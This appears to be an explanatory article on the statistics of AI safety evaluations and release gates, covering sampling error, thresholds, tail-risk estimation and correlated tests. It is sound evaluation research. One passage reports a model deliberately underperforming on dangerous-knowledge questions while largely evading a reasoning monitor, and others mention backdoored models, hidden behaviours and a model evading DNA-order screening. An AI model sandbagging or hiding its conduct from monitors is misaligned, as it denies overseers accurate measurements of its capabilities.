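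When a formula is inconvenient, a program can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results. It has to draw whole groups of related items rather than single items, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. The paper also describes a check that compares two samples from the same model. A method that finds a difference between them is unsound. The paper cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Developers can do these calculations with the free Python package presented in *evalci* (2026), which compares models item by item and allows for groups.

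### Picking out tied models after seeing the scores

The intervals also assume that the developer chose the two models before testing them. Suppose instead that it tests many candidates and keeps those that tie with A. Across all the candidates, true failure rates follow a bell curve with a mean 2 points above A's and a standard deviation of 1 point, and each comparison with A has a standard error of about 0.77 points. Most candidates are worse than A, so those that tie were usually lucky on this test, and their true failure rates average about 0.75 points above A's. If A's true rate is 5%, the average tied candidate would give 57 or 58 unsafe replies per 1,000 requests.

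Pollanen similarly warns that guarantees about release gates apply to a candidate drawn before the evaluation, not to a winner picked afterwards from those that passed.

The simplest remedy is to test A and the chosen candidate again on new items. Otherwise, the developer can use a stricter significance level. If it compares 20 candidates with A and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any of them equivalent, each test must use a level of 0.25%. For a candidate that disagrees with A on 6% of requests, the smallest margin at which a tie counts as equivalence rises from 1.3 to 2.2 points, so B would no longer pass with a 2-point margin.

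Reusing a test causes a subtler form of selection. If developers learn after each attempt whether a model passed, they can gradually adapt their models to the test's items. For the task that took 46,000 labels with one model, Renggli and colleagues calculate that testing 32 models in a row takes about 63,000 labels if the developers don't see the results, and about 157,000 if they learn each result before building the next model.

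### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

Two models that give no unsafe replies to 1,000 requests are tied at zero, but one might fail once in 10,000 tries and the other once in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure rates this low. The researchers first gave 313 harmful requests to five small models and, for each request, compared one reply at temperature 0 with 10,000 replies at temperature 1. With a single reply, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. The higher temperature may explain part of the rise, but it was the same for both models, so it can't by itself explain the gap between them.

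Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, which draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for how much more often that version produces them. They make the unsafe version by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. For k replies, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/k) × Σ (probability of the reply under the original model / its probability under the unsafe version)

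where the sum covers only the harmful replies. Suppose 250 of 500 replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write each of them. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, a developer would have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one failure at that rate. In the experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

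The developer needs access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have. The estimate will also tend to be too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does. Grader error matters much more at such low rates. If a grader wrongly marks one safe reply in 1,000 as harmful, 10,000 ordinary replies will contain about ten false failures for every real one. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a request, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A developer comparing two models on rare failures should therefore estimate the probability for several wordings of each request.

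## Setting the threshold for one test

The hypothetical developer releases any model that gives at most 50 unsafe replies to 1,000 requests. Few real developers publish a rule this simple. Most release thresholds for the strongest models are described in words, and developers usually use the numbers they do publish to inform a judgement, not as a strict cutoff.

### Thresholds that developers use

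*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 developers' policies by the testing organization METR, describes capability thresholds as levels at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, contains a typical example. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. The definition doesn't include a score. OpenAI decided from automated tests and expert assessments that Astra met the definition, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

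The same document does give numbers for biology. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached its High level, meaning it could help a novice create a known biological threat. Each test has an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts did, and a score above it is a warning.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
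| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column because its models refuse some questions they could have answered. By that measure Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. This led to safeguards rather than a ban on release. On the 60-question test, Astra's two scores amount to 38 and 54 questions and the threshold to 48, so whether it exceeded the threshold depended on how refusals were treated. The thresholds are also estimates. OpenAI based the one for unpublished protocols on 12 experts.

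Anthropic took a similar approach in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which sets "benchmarks of notable capability". One of them uses the same virology test as OpenAI, but Anthropic set its benchmark at the average expert's score of 22.1%, while OpenAI's is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that scored 25% would therefore pass Anthropic's benchmark but not OpenAI's. Opus 5 scored 59%, which is above both. It also scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two longer virology tasks with a benchmark of 0.80.

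Opus 5 exceeded a benchmark on each of two further tests that Anthropic uses to judge whether a model could help a well-resourced team develop novel weapons. These results didn't decide the release either. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for that ability, based on evidence that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was stronger in the field.

The closest real counterpart to the invented threshold comes from xAI's safety framework of December 2025, which required a model to stay below two maximum rates to be deployed (xAI, 2025). The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The framework doesn't give the number of restricted questions.

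Even these limits left room for judgement. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes an earlier version of the framework, which had the same two limits. xAI had written that one coding model's MASK results raised no serious concern, because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. The post objects that the criterion made no exception for a model's intended use. It also notes that xAI did not specify whether the 1-in-20 limit applied when users tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

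In June 2026 xAI replaced the framework with one that has neither number. It refers instead to risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). Such a judgement can reflect which items a model fails, but outsiders can't check it the way they could check a count.

### Opposite verdicts for equal models

A fixed limit on a count has problems of its own, beginning with chance. Suppose A and B both have a true failure rate of exactly 5%. Each will then give more than 50 unsafe replies on about half of all the tests of 1,000 requests that the developer might have drawn up. Whether both exceed the limit on the same tests depends on c, the correlation between their failures:

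chance of opposite verdicts = arccos(c) / π

To see why, draw two arrows from one point, one for each model, so that the cosine of the angle between them is c. The luck of a particular test is a third arrow pointing in a random direction. It favours a model if it points less than 90° away from that model's arrow. The third arrow favours one model but not the other in two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the first two arrows, so the chance is that angle divided by 180°. (This relies on both totals following a bell curve, which is a good approximation for 1,000 items.)

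For A and B, the correlation is 0.37, so the angle is 68° and the chance of opposite verdicts is 38%. That chance would be 50% if the two models' failures were independent, and about 15% even if the models disagreed on only 1% of requests.

The formula also applies to two runs of one model on the same requests. In the invented example, two runs of the same model disagree on 2.2% of requests, averaged over A and B, which gives a correlation of 0.77 between runs. At that correlation, a model exactly at the threshold would get a different verdict on its second run 22% of the time.

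Opposite verdicts become rarer as the models' true failure rate moves away from the threshold. The next table gives the calculated frequency of opposite verdicts when A and B have the same true failure rate, the correlation is 0.37 and the threshold is 5% of items.

| True failure rate of both models | 1,000 items, limit 50 | 4,000 items, limit 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 38% | 38% |
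| 5.5% | 31% | 13% |
| 6% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 7% | 1% | below 0.1% |

A longer test narrows the range of true rates in which chance decides the verdict, but however long it is, chance still decides the verdict for two models whose true rate is exactly 5%. Releasing one of them and rejecting the other does little harm in itself, since both are at the limit, but the verdicts are not evidence that the released model is safer.

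### Testing many candidates

Chance does more damage when a developer has many candidates. One with a true failure rate of 6% is over the limit, and it passes the test of 1,000 requests about 10% of the time. Suppose ten such candidates take the test. How likely it is that at least one passes depends on how much their failures overlap:

| The ten candidates' failures | Chance that at least one passes |
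|---|---|
| On identical items | 10% |
| Correlation of 0.37 between each pair | 47% |
| Independent | 65% |

In every row, an average of one of the ten candidates passes. If the candidates fail on identical items, they all pass or fail together, so usually none passes. If they fail on different items, each has a separate chance of passing, which makes it more likely that at least one will. A developer that trains a varied set of models and releases whichever one passes is therefore more likely to release an unfit model than a developer whose candidates are near-copies.

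On a test for dangerous capability, reporting the highest of several scores errs on the side of caution, because any luck in that score makes the model look more dangerous. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5. It ran its biology tests on several snapshots of the model, including one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each test. A developer that picks the checkpoint with the fewest unsafe replies errs in the other direction, because luck then makes the model look safer than it is.

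### Requiring the upper confidence limit to pass

The usual way to account for sampling error is to compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit rather than the observed rate. The 95% upper limit is the true failure rate at which a model would have this few failures or fewer only 5% of the time. For 50 failures in 1,000 it is about 6.3%, so we can't conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of either A or B is at most 5%.

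For a threshold t and n items, the number of failures that a candidate may have is roughly

n × t − 1.645 × √(n × t × (1 − t))

In the example this is 50 − 1.645 × 6.9, or about 38. The developer hasn't changed its mind about what rate is acceptable. It has changed who bears the risk of bad luck, as the chances of passing under each rule show:

| True failure rate | Passes if 50 failures are allowed | Passes if 38 are allowed |
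|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 4% | 95% | 41% |
| 5% | 54% | 4% |
| 6% | 10% | 0.1% |

The stricter rule rejects nearly all the unfit candidates, but also most of those with a true failure rate of 4%, which the developer would have been happy to release. A larger test rejects fewer of these. With 4,000 requests, a candidate can pass with about 177 failures, or 4.4%, compared with 3.8% for 1,000 requests. If the developer is choosing among ten candidates and wants at most a 5% chance of passing any whose true failure rate is too high, it can use a 99.5% confidence limit for each, which allows 32 failures in 1,000 requests.

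A published threshold means little without the number of test items. If xAI's set had 100 restricted questions, a model that answered four would meet the threshold of 1 in 20, but the upper confidence limit on its rate would be 8.9%. If the set had 2,000 questions and the model answered 80, the observed rate would still be 4%, but the upper confidence limit would be 4.8%.

The same reasoning applies to a capability test, where the developer wants to show that a model's success rate is low enough. On the 108 questions about published protocols, GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score was 45.4%, almost nine percentage points below the threshold of 54%. But if OpenAI asked each question once, the upper limit on the model's success rate is about 53.7%, barely under the threshold. The threshold also came from only 19 scientists, so the score is weaker evidence than the nine-point gap suggests.

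A low threshold requires a long test even if the model never fails. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 items without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If the developer allows one failure, the test needs 473 items. For a threshold of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 items without a failure.

### A Bayesian gate

A Bayesian gate bases its verdict on the calculated probability that a candidate is unfit. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe one that their employer, an Italian company, uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. They compared it with a naive gate in a simulation. Both gates measure the candidate against a baseline version instead of a fixed threshold.

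The naive gate promotes a candidate if its observed pass rate is at most 3 points below the baseline's. The Bayesian gate starts by treating every pass rate as equally plausible, then updates on the results in each category of items. It then calculates the probability that the candidate's true rate is more than 3 points below the baseline's. It blocks the candidate if that probability is 80% or more, sends the case to a human reviewer if the probability is lower but above a second limit, and otherwise promotes the candidate.

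Zeloni and colleagues simulated tests of 20 to 200 items, 1,000 times each. The baseline passed 80% to 90% of items, depending on the category, and the candidate was 5 points worse, the same or 5 points better. The table shows how often each gate promoted the candidate, as a range across test sizes.

| Candidate | Naive gate | Bayesian gate, review from 50% | Bayesian gate, review from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
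| 5 points worse | 29–42% | 30–44% | 22–35% |
| Unchanged | 56–82% | 61–83% | 51–76% |
| 5 points better | 77–99.8% | 77–99.8% | 72–99.4% |

With review from 50%, the Bayesian gate was no better than the naive one at stopping worse candidates. This is expected because the probability falls below 50% at about the point where the observed pass rate is less than 3 points below the baseline's, so the two gates are almost the same rule. The improvement in the last column comes from the lower limit for review, as Zeloni and colleagues say, but this stricter version also blocks or sends to review between 24% and 49% of unchanged candidates.

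Even the stricter version is lenient by the usual standards of evidence, because it promotes a candidate with almost a 40% probability of being more than 3 points worse. A developer could require that probability to be below 5%. On tests of 200 items, that rule would promote only about 1% of the worse candidates, but also only about 22% of the unchanged ones, according to a bell-curve approximation. At these test sizes, no limit gives both safety and a reasonable rate of release.

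The gate could compare the two versions more precisely without adding items. It treats their results as independent, although both versions answer the same questions. In the simulation the results are independent, and two versions of equal quality have different outcomes on about 23% of items. If two real versions disagreed on only 10% of items, a paired calculation would reduce the standard error of the difference from 3.4 to 2.2 points. The rule with a 5% limit would then promote about 38% of the unchanged candidates instead of 22%. Zeloni and colleagues defend the simpler method as cautious because it errs towards review and blocking. It does send more doubtful cases to review, but overstating the uncertainty also pulls the probability towards 50%, which makes it harder to reach the 80% needed to block a clearly worse version.

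### What a margin for error does not cover

Both methods account for chance in which items are drawn, but not for an error that would recur on every set of items. Zeloni and colleagues give an example of such an error in the grader. They had a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, judge whether 1,200 answers stuck to the documents supplied. Given one answer that did and one that did not, it would have scored the first higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its output was always in the correct format and came with plausible explanations, so nothing in it revealed the problem. A precise confidence limit calculated from such verdicts would still be of almost no use.

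A threshold on a capability test is set on the assumption that the model is trying, but a model could do worse on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a drop several times the sampling error of a test this size. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately missed. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

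A margin for error also doesn't affect which items a model fails. Two candidates that each fail 38 of the 1,000 requests both pass the stricter limit, but they can still disagree on as many as 76 requests. Lowering the limit reduces the maximum possible disagreement only in proportion.

### When use changes

Which items a model fails begins to affect its failure rate as soon as people use it differently from the way the test assumes. Give every item a weight equal to its share of actual use. Items that both models pass or both fail add the same amount to each model's failure rate, so they cancel out of the difference:

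B's failure rate − A's failure rate = share of use on items that only B fails − share of use on items that only A fails

The gap therefore can't exceed the share of use that falls on items where the models disagree. On the invented test the two shares are 3% each and the gap is zero. Suppose the 30 requests that only B fails become more common, while everything else stays as it was:

| How much more common B's own 30 failures become | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Largest possible gap |
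|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0 points |
| 2 times | 4.9% | 7.8% | 8.7 points |
| 5 times | 4.5% | 15.2% | 16.1 points |
| 10 times | 3.9% | 25.2% | 26.0 points |

With five times the weight, those 30 requests count as 150 out of a new total of 1,120. A still has 50 weighted failures, while B now has 170. The two models had tied exactly at the threshold, and the change in weighting alone has made B's failure rate more than three times A's.

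A shift in this direction is quite likely on a safety test. People who want harmful help repeat the requests that work and pass them on, so the requests a model fails on tend to be sent more often than the ones it handles safely. An ordinary change of customers can have the same effect, for instance if a company starts selling a general assistant to chemists.

The test may also have been unlike actual use from the start. OpenAI built one of its safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A test built from one model's failures can also be unfair to that model. If a developer built a new test only from A's 50 failures, A would fail every item and B would fail 40%, although they tied on the original 1,000 requests. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests. It expected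 older models to do badly because the prompts came from attempts to break those models, so their lower scores are partly a result of how OpenAI chose the items.

The limit on the gap applies only to requests like those in the test. It can also overstate the danger when some disagreements come from random variation between runs, because it treats each outcome as fixed. For failures that occur at random, the developer should replace each disagreement with the difference between the two models' failure probabilities on that item. In the earlier example, where A gives unsafe replies to a random 10% of scam requests and B to a random 10% of poison requests, the gap would be at most 10 points, even if everyone asked about poisons.

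### Whether it should matter which items fail

A defender of the simple count could respond that developers limit unsafe replies to prevent harm, and that looking at individual items misses this purpose. If every unsafe reply does equal harm, and people use the model as the test assumes, then A and B can be expected to do the same total harm. Their failures hurt different people, but neither group has a better claim to protection. A rule based on individual items might keep a model with 50 failures and reject one with 40, merely because the 40 were new. Someone would also have to rank the harms, which would give a developer room to argue for a favourite candidate, whereas anyone can check a count.

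This argument is correct given its premises, so a count is a sensible default when a developer knows little about the items. But the argument is for limiting average harm, and a count measures average harm only if all failures are equally bad. Suppose an unsafe reply about poisons does ten times the harm of one about scam emails. A and B each fail 50 items, 20 of which are the same. If all of A's failures concern scams and B's other 30 concern poisons, A's total is 50 units of harm and B's is 20 + 300, or 320. Anyone who wants to limit average harm should therefore want the developer to weight the items by harm, which requires item-by-item results.

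Two models can have the same weighted average but very different worst cases, so weighting doesn't end the dispute. For example, one model might give 50 unsafe replies about scams and another five about poisons, with each model doing 50 units of harm over 1,000 requests. Long proposes also judging models by *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance that averages the harm in the worst share of outcomes. Over the worst 1%, or ten replies, the first model averages 1 unit and the second averages 5.

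If the weights are right, the two models do the same total harm, and someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer the first. The worst-case measure matters to people who think that no number of scam emails is as bad as a poisoning. It also matters when the weights are doubtful, as they usually are for the most serious harms, because few experts could defend choosing a factor of 10 rather than 100. Long also suggests comparing the average harm to different groups of people, since a low overall rate can hide a high rate for a small group.

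Some developers already have rules that depend on which items fail. In the system described by Zeloni and colleagues, certain critical failures, such as revealing personal data, block a release whatever the average score. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus without alerting the companies that screen DNA orders. The test covers ten pathogens and several screening methods. The lower level of concern applies if the model evades at least one method for every pathogen, and the higher level applies if it evades every method for at least one pathogen.

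If there were four screening methods, a model that evaded one method for each of the ten pathogens would have ten successes and reach the lower level. A model that evaded all four for a single pathogen would have only four successes but reach the higher level. The rule makes sense because one order that gets past every screening method is more dangerous than ten that would each be caught by another method. Claude Opus 5 evaded at least one method for seven of the ten pathogens, too few to reach the lower level. Anthropic says it isn't confident that differences on this test carry over to real attempts.

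A defender of the count can answer the point about changed use more easily, because the developer can test again when use changes, though it has to notice the change first. The developer can also estimate the new failure rate without running either model again, by reweighting the item-by-item results, but only if it kept those results as well as the two scores.

Existing safeguards can also work better on one model than on another with the same number of unsafe replies. Suppose the developer released A some time ago, studied its failures and built a filter that stops 80% of unsafe replies about scams. The filter reduces A's 50 unsafe replies, all about scams, to 10. It reduces the 20 failures B shares with A to 4 but stops none of B's 30 unsafe replies about poisons, so 34 get through. Although the models tie on the original test, B's users would receive more than three times as many unsafe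 replies as A's.

Real safeguards are often this specific. Anthropic's June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the model's system prompt, its standing instructions, on claude.ai. The change doesn't protect people who use the model through another company's product, unless that company makes a similar one. In its 2025 framework, xAI described filters for a list of narrow topics in biology and chemistry, but said that to prevent cyberattacks it relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. The filters would therefore have provided extra protection if a model failed mainly on chemistry, but not if an equally scored model failed mainly on hacking.

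This objection doesn't rule out the count either if the developer tests each model with its safeguards on, since that would reveal the difference between 10 and 34. But OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks without the safeguards used in deployment, to make sure that the model itself behaves well. That is a good reason to test the bare model, but two models that tie on such a test may still differ in how many unsafe replies reach users. A developer that sets a threshold for the bare model therefore needs a second one for the model with its safeguards on.

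## Combining several tests in one release decision

A developer with two thresholds, such as one for the model without safeguards and one for the model with them, has to decide what to do with a candidate that meets only one. Developers usually require a pass on every test. A more general rule is to release any candidate that passes at least r of k tests, where the developer chooses r from 1 to k.

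Any such rule can clear an unacceptable candidate or reject an acceptable one. Raising r makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Pollanen calculates both effects in an October 2026 preprint, using assumed error rates, not measurements of any developer's actual release gate.

### What independent tests can achieve

Each test has a *miss rate*, the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes it, and a *false-alarm rate*, the chance that an acceptable candidate fails it. With a limit of 50, the invented safety test has a miss rate of about 10% for a candidate with a true failure rate of 6%, and a false-alarm rate of about 5% for one with a true rate of 4%, as calculated in the previous section. Pollanen assumes a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5% for every test, and 100 unacceptable candidates for each acceptable one.

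What the developer wants to know is the gate's *precision*, the probability that a candidate is acceptable given that it cleared:

precision = acceptable candidates cleared / all candidates cleared (both as expected numbers)

If the tests err independently and a candidate must pass all of them, simple multiplication gives the results for 1,000 unacceptable and 10 acceptable candidates:

| Tests, all of which must be passed | Unacceptable candidates cleared | Acceptable candidates cleared | Precision |
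|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 9.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 90 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 6.6 | 99% |

With eight tests, requiring a pass on every one gives 99% precision but rejects a third of the acceptable candidates. Using more tests and allowing some failures works better. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes gives 99.6% precision and keeps nearly every acceptable candidate, whereas requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of them.

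Pollanen therefore recommends the smallest r that meets the precision target, because it keeps the most acceptable candidates. A developer that looked only at precision would always require every pass. Requiring 17 of 20 passes and requiring all 20 both give a precision that rounds to 100%, but the first rule keeps 98% of the acceptable candidates and the second keeps 36%.

### Tests that err together

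Real tests often share their blind spots. A flaw that one test overlooks is likely to escape a similar test too. Pollanen represents this with a hidden factor, θ, that affects all of a candidate's results:

score on test j = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × εⱼ

Both θ and ε follow a standard normal distribution, but each candidate has one θ for all tests and a new ε for each test. A candidate passes a test if its score is above a cutoff set so that 30% of unacceptable candidates and 95% of acceptable ones pass. For an unacceptable candidate, θ describes how hard its flaw is for tests in general to detect. The correlation ρ determines how much θ affects the score. When ρ is 0, the tests err independently, and when it is close to 1, they nearly always give the same result.

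With a correlation of 0.3 between tests, an unacceptable candidate that has passed one test has a 43% chance of passing another, instead of 30%. The effect starts small but grows with each test, because the tests remove candidates with obvious flaws and leave those with better-hidden ones. A candidate whose flaw is hidden to an average degree passes all eight tests about once in 40,000 tries, while one whose flaw is two standard deviations better hidden passes all eight about once in ten.

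Pollanen's formula implies that about nine of the 1,000 unacceptable candidates now pass all eight tests, and the gate's precision drops from 99% to about 45%. A ninth test of the same kind would catch only a quarter of those nine, although it would catch 70% of untested unacceptable candidates.

Pollanen's ρ is the correlation between two tests across many candidates, calculated separately for acceptable and unacceptable ones, whereas the 0.37 in the earlier sections is the correlation between models A and B across the requests in one test. The results of A and B on a single test contain no information about ρ. The expected number of false releases from a pass-all gate rises when tests err together on unacceptable candidates, but as the previous section showed, the expected number of false releases does not change when candidates fail on the same items.

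With the same error rates and pool, Pollanen calculates how many tests a pass-all gate needs:

| Correlation between tests | Tests for 90% precision | Tests for 99% precision | Acceptable candidates kept at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 5,182 | 10% |

A pass-all gate rejects more acceptable candidates because of the extra tests, not because the tests are correlated. With 20 tests, it passes 56% of acceptable candidates at a correlation of 0.3, compared with 36% when the tests are independent, because false alarms also cluster. But at a correlation of 0.3, 20 tests give a precision of only 86%, and each test added to raise it gives acceptable candidates another chance to fail.

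Stronger correlation also rules out a lenient rule. At a correlation of 0.1, a developer can still reach 99% precision by requiring 34 passes out of 40, which keeps 97% of acceptable candidates. At 0.3, no rule with 40 tests reaches that precision. With 80 tests, the developer can reach it only by requiring a pass on every test, which keeps 28% of acceptable candidates.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar point about using several layers of safety techniques to protect people from AI systems. If every technique fails under the same conditions, the extra layers add no protection.

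### Twelve tests for 500 checkpoints

Pollanen applies the model to a team that has 500 checkpoints and expects 10 of them to be acceptable. The team has 12 tests with the usual error rates and assumes a correlation of 0.2, but has never measured it. The next table shows the results if the true correlation is 0.2 and if it is 0.4.

| Passes required | Precision at 0.2 | False releases at 0.2 | Precision at 0.4 | False releases at 0.4 |
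|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 57% | 7.2 | 27% | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 79% | 2.3 | 40% | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 93.7% | 0.4 | 61.6% | 4.3 |

Even under the team's assumption about the correlation, no rule reaches 99% precision. Requiring all 12 passes comes closest, but the team would still have to openly lower its standard or find more tests. If the correlation is 0.4, more than a third of the checkpoints that pass all 12 tests will be unacceptable on average. Being wrong about the correlation lowers precision by 32 points, twice as much as relaxing the rule from 12 passes to 11. The correlation matters even more for planning, because a rule that requires passing every test needs 22 tests to reach 99% precision at a correlation of 0.2, but 216 at 0.4.

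The team might notice that something was wrong from the number of checkpoints that cleared, since it would expect between six and seven at a correlation of 0.2 but about 11 at 0.4. But it could not identify the cause from a surplus alone, because a pool with more acceptable checkpoints than expected would also produce one.

### Why public scores do not reveal the correlation

A developer can't estimate ρ from a public table of models and test scores, because such tables mix acceptable and unacceptable models without showing which are which. Suppose two tests err independently, with the error rates above, and half of the models in the table are acceptable. Acceptable models tend to pass both tests and unacceptable ones tend to fail both, so the pass-or-fail results have a correlation of 0.45 over the whole table, even though the correlation within each group is zero.

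Low correlations in such tables aren't reassuring either. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four safety tests for AI agents and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models alike (agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). The tests' errors may be independent, but it is equally possible that the tests measure different things, since the researchers chose them to cover several kinds of risk. Pollanen's model, however, assumes that every test is an imperfect indicator of the same criterion.

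Public data can still suggest where shared errors come from. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of tests. Among the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those graded by a language model tended to rank the models similarly. Once the researchers accounted for this kind of grading, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings among these tests. When they divided test formats more finely, a shared subject did predict similar rankings, but only half as strongly as a shared format. The pool of models was mixed, so none of these results estimates ρ, but they are a good reason to suspect that a dozen tests with the same grader give fewer than a dozen independent chances to catch a flaw.

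*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* describes two coronavirus tests that complement each other, a PCR test and an antibody test. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then the PCR test may no longer find the virus, so the two tests tend to miss infected people at different stages. A developer would similarly want tests that miss different candidates, and could look for them by varying the graders, the item sources and the ways of questioning the model.

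The single hidden factor is a simplification. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed their eight safety tests together, one factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities and fitted the data poorly. Three factors, which they interpret as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of harm in context, explained 77%. Their pool was also mixed. But if test errors cluster too, a gate with ten tests of strictness and two of truthfulness will behave differently from one with six of each, even though Pollanen's formula gives both the same precision. The formula also assumes that all tests have the same error rates and that errors are equally correlated among acceptable and unacceptable candidates. If the correlations differ between the two groups, requiring more passes does not always raise precision.

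### Certifying a gate with labelled candidates

A developer can avoid the hidden factor altogether by trying the gate on candidates already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. Pollanen's procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the tests, their thresholds and a shortlist of rules before looking at the results.
2. Run the tests on labelled candidates that resemble those the gate will face.
3. For each rule, calculate an exact upper confidence limit U on the share of unacceptable candidates that clear, and a lower limit L on the share of acceptable ones that clear.
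4. Choose the most lenient rule whose guaranteed precision, L / (L + 100 × U), meets the target. (The 100 is the number of unacceptable candidates per acceptable one in the pool.)

These are the exact binomial limits that the previous section used for failure rates, with candidates in place of test items. Searching the shortlist doesn't invalidate the guarantee as long as all the limits hold at once. With 20 rules there are 40 limits, so an overall error risk of 5% leaves 0.125% for each.

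This requires many candidates. Suppose the developer has already shown that its gate keeps at least 30% of acceptable candidates. To guarantee 99% precision, U must then be at most about 1 in 33,000. If none of N unacceptable candidates clears, the upper limit at the 0.125% level is about 6.7/N. The developer therefore needs roughly 221,000 unacceptable candidates, and the gate must reject all of them. If one clears, the developer needs about 297,000.

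The developer needs so many unacceptable candidates mostly because acceptable ones are rare and the target is strict. With one rule instead of 20, the developer would still need about 122,000. A target of 90% would reduce the original figure to about 20,000, and a pool with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable candidates would reduce it to about 2,200.

The largest real collections are far smaller than 221,000. For the TrojAI programme, an American intelligence research agency had models built with hidden backdoors to test methods of detecting them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, the programme's final report). *Selective Amnesia* (2022) used five rounds of the programme's competition, which had between 960 and 3,114 models each, including clean ones. Even if all 3,114 had been unacceptable and a gate had rejected every one, the result would guarantee 99% precision only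 for a pool with at most 1.4 unacceptable candidates per acceptable one, again assuming that the gate keeps 30% of acceptable candidates.

The labelled candidates must also have the kinds of flaw that are likely to occur in practice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one of 14 hidden behaviours into each of 56 models. An automated investigator using their most effective tool identified the behaviour in about 85% of its attempts on models that had learned it from documents describing it. The overall results imply a success rate of only about 31% on models that had learned it from example conversations. A developer that measured its miss rate on the first group would greatly underestimate the miss rate on the second.

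Checkpoints from a single training run don't solve the shortage. They share a base model, data and training method, so they may all have the same flaw. If a gate rejects 490 unacceptable checkpoints that all learned the same flaw from the same data, the developer has seen it catch only one flaw. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) treats score differences among the last checkpoints of one run as noise, and uses separately trained models to judge whether a test can distinguish good models from bad ones. Binomial limits require independent candidates, and the developer has no grounds for assuming that these checkpoints are independent.

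The same problem affects the probability that at least one of the 10 acceptable checkpoints in the 500-checkpoint case passes all 12 tests. It is 99.99% if the checkpoints pass or fail independently, but only 62% if they all pass or fail together.

### With only a handful of candidates

Many developers have only three or four finished candidates, rather than 500 checkpoints, so they can't estimate the correlation from their own results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two measures of agent safety across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

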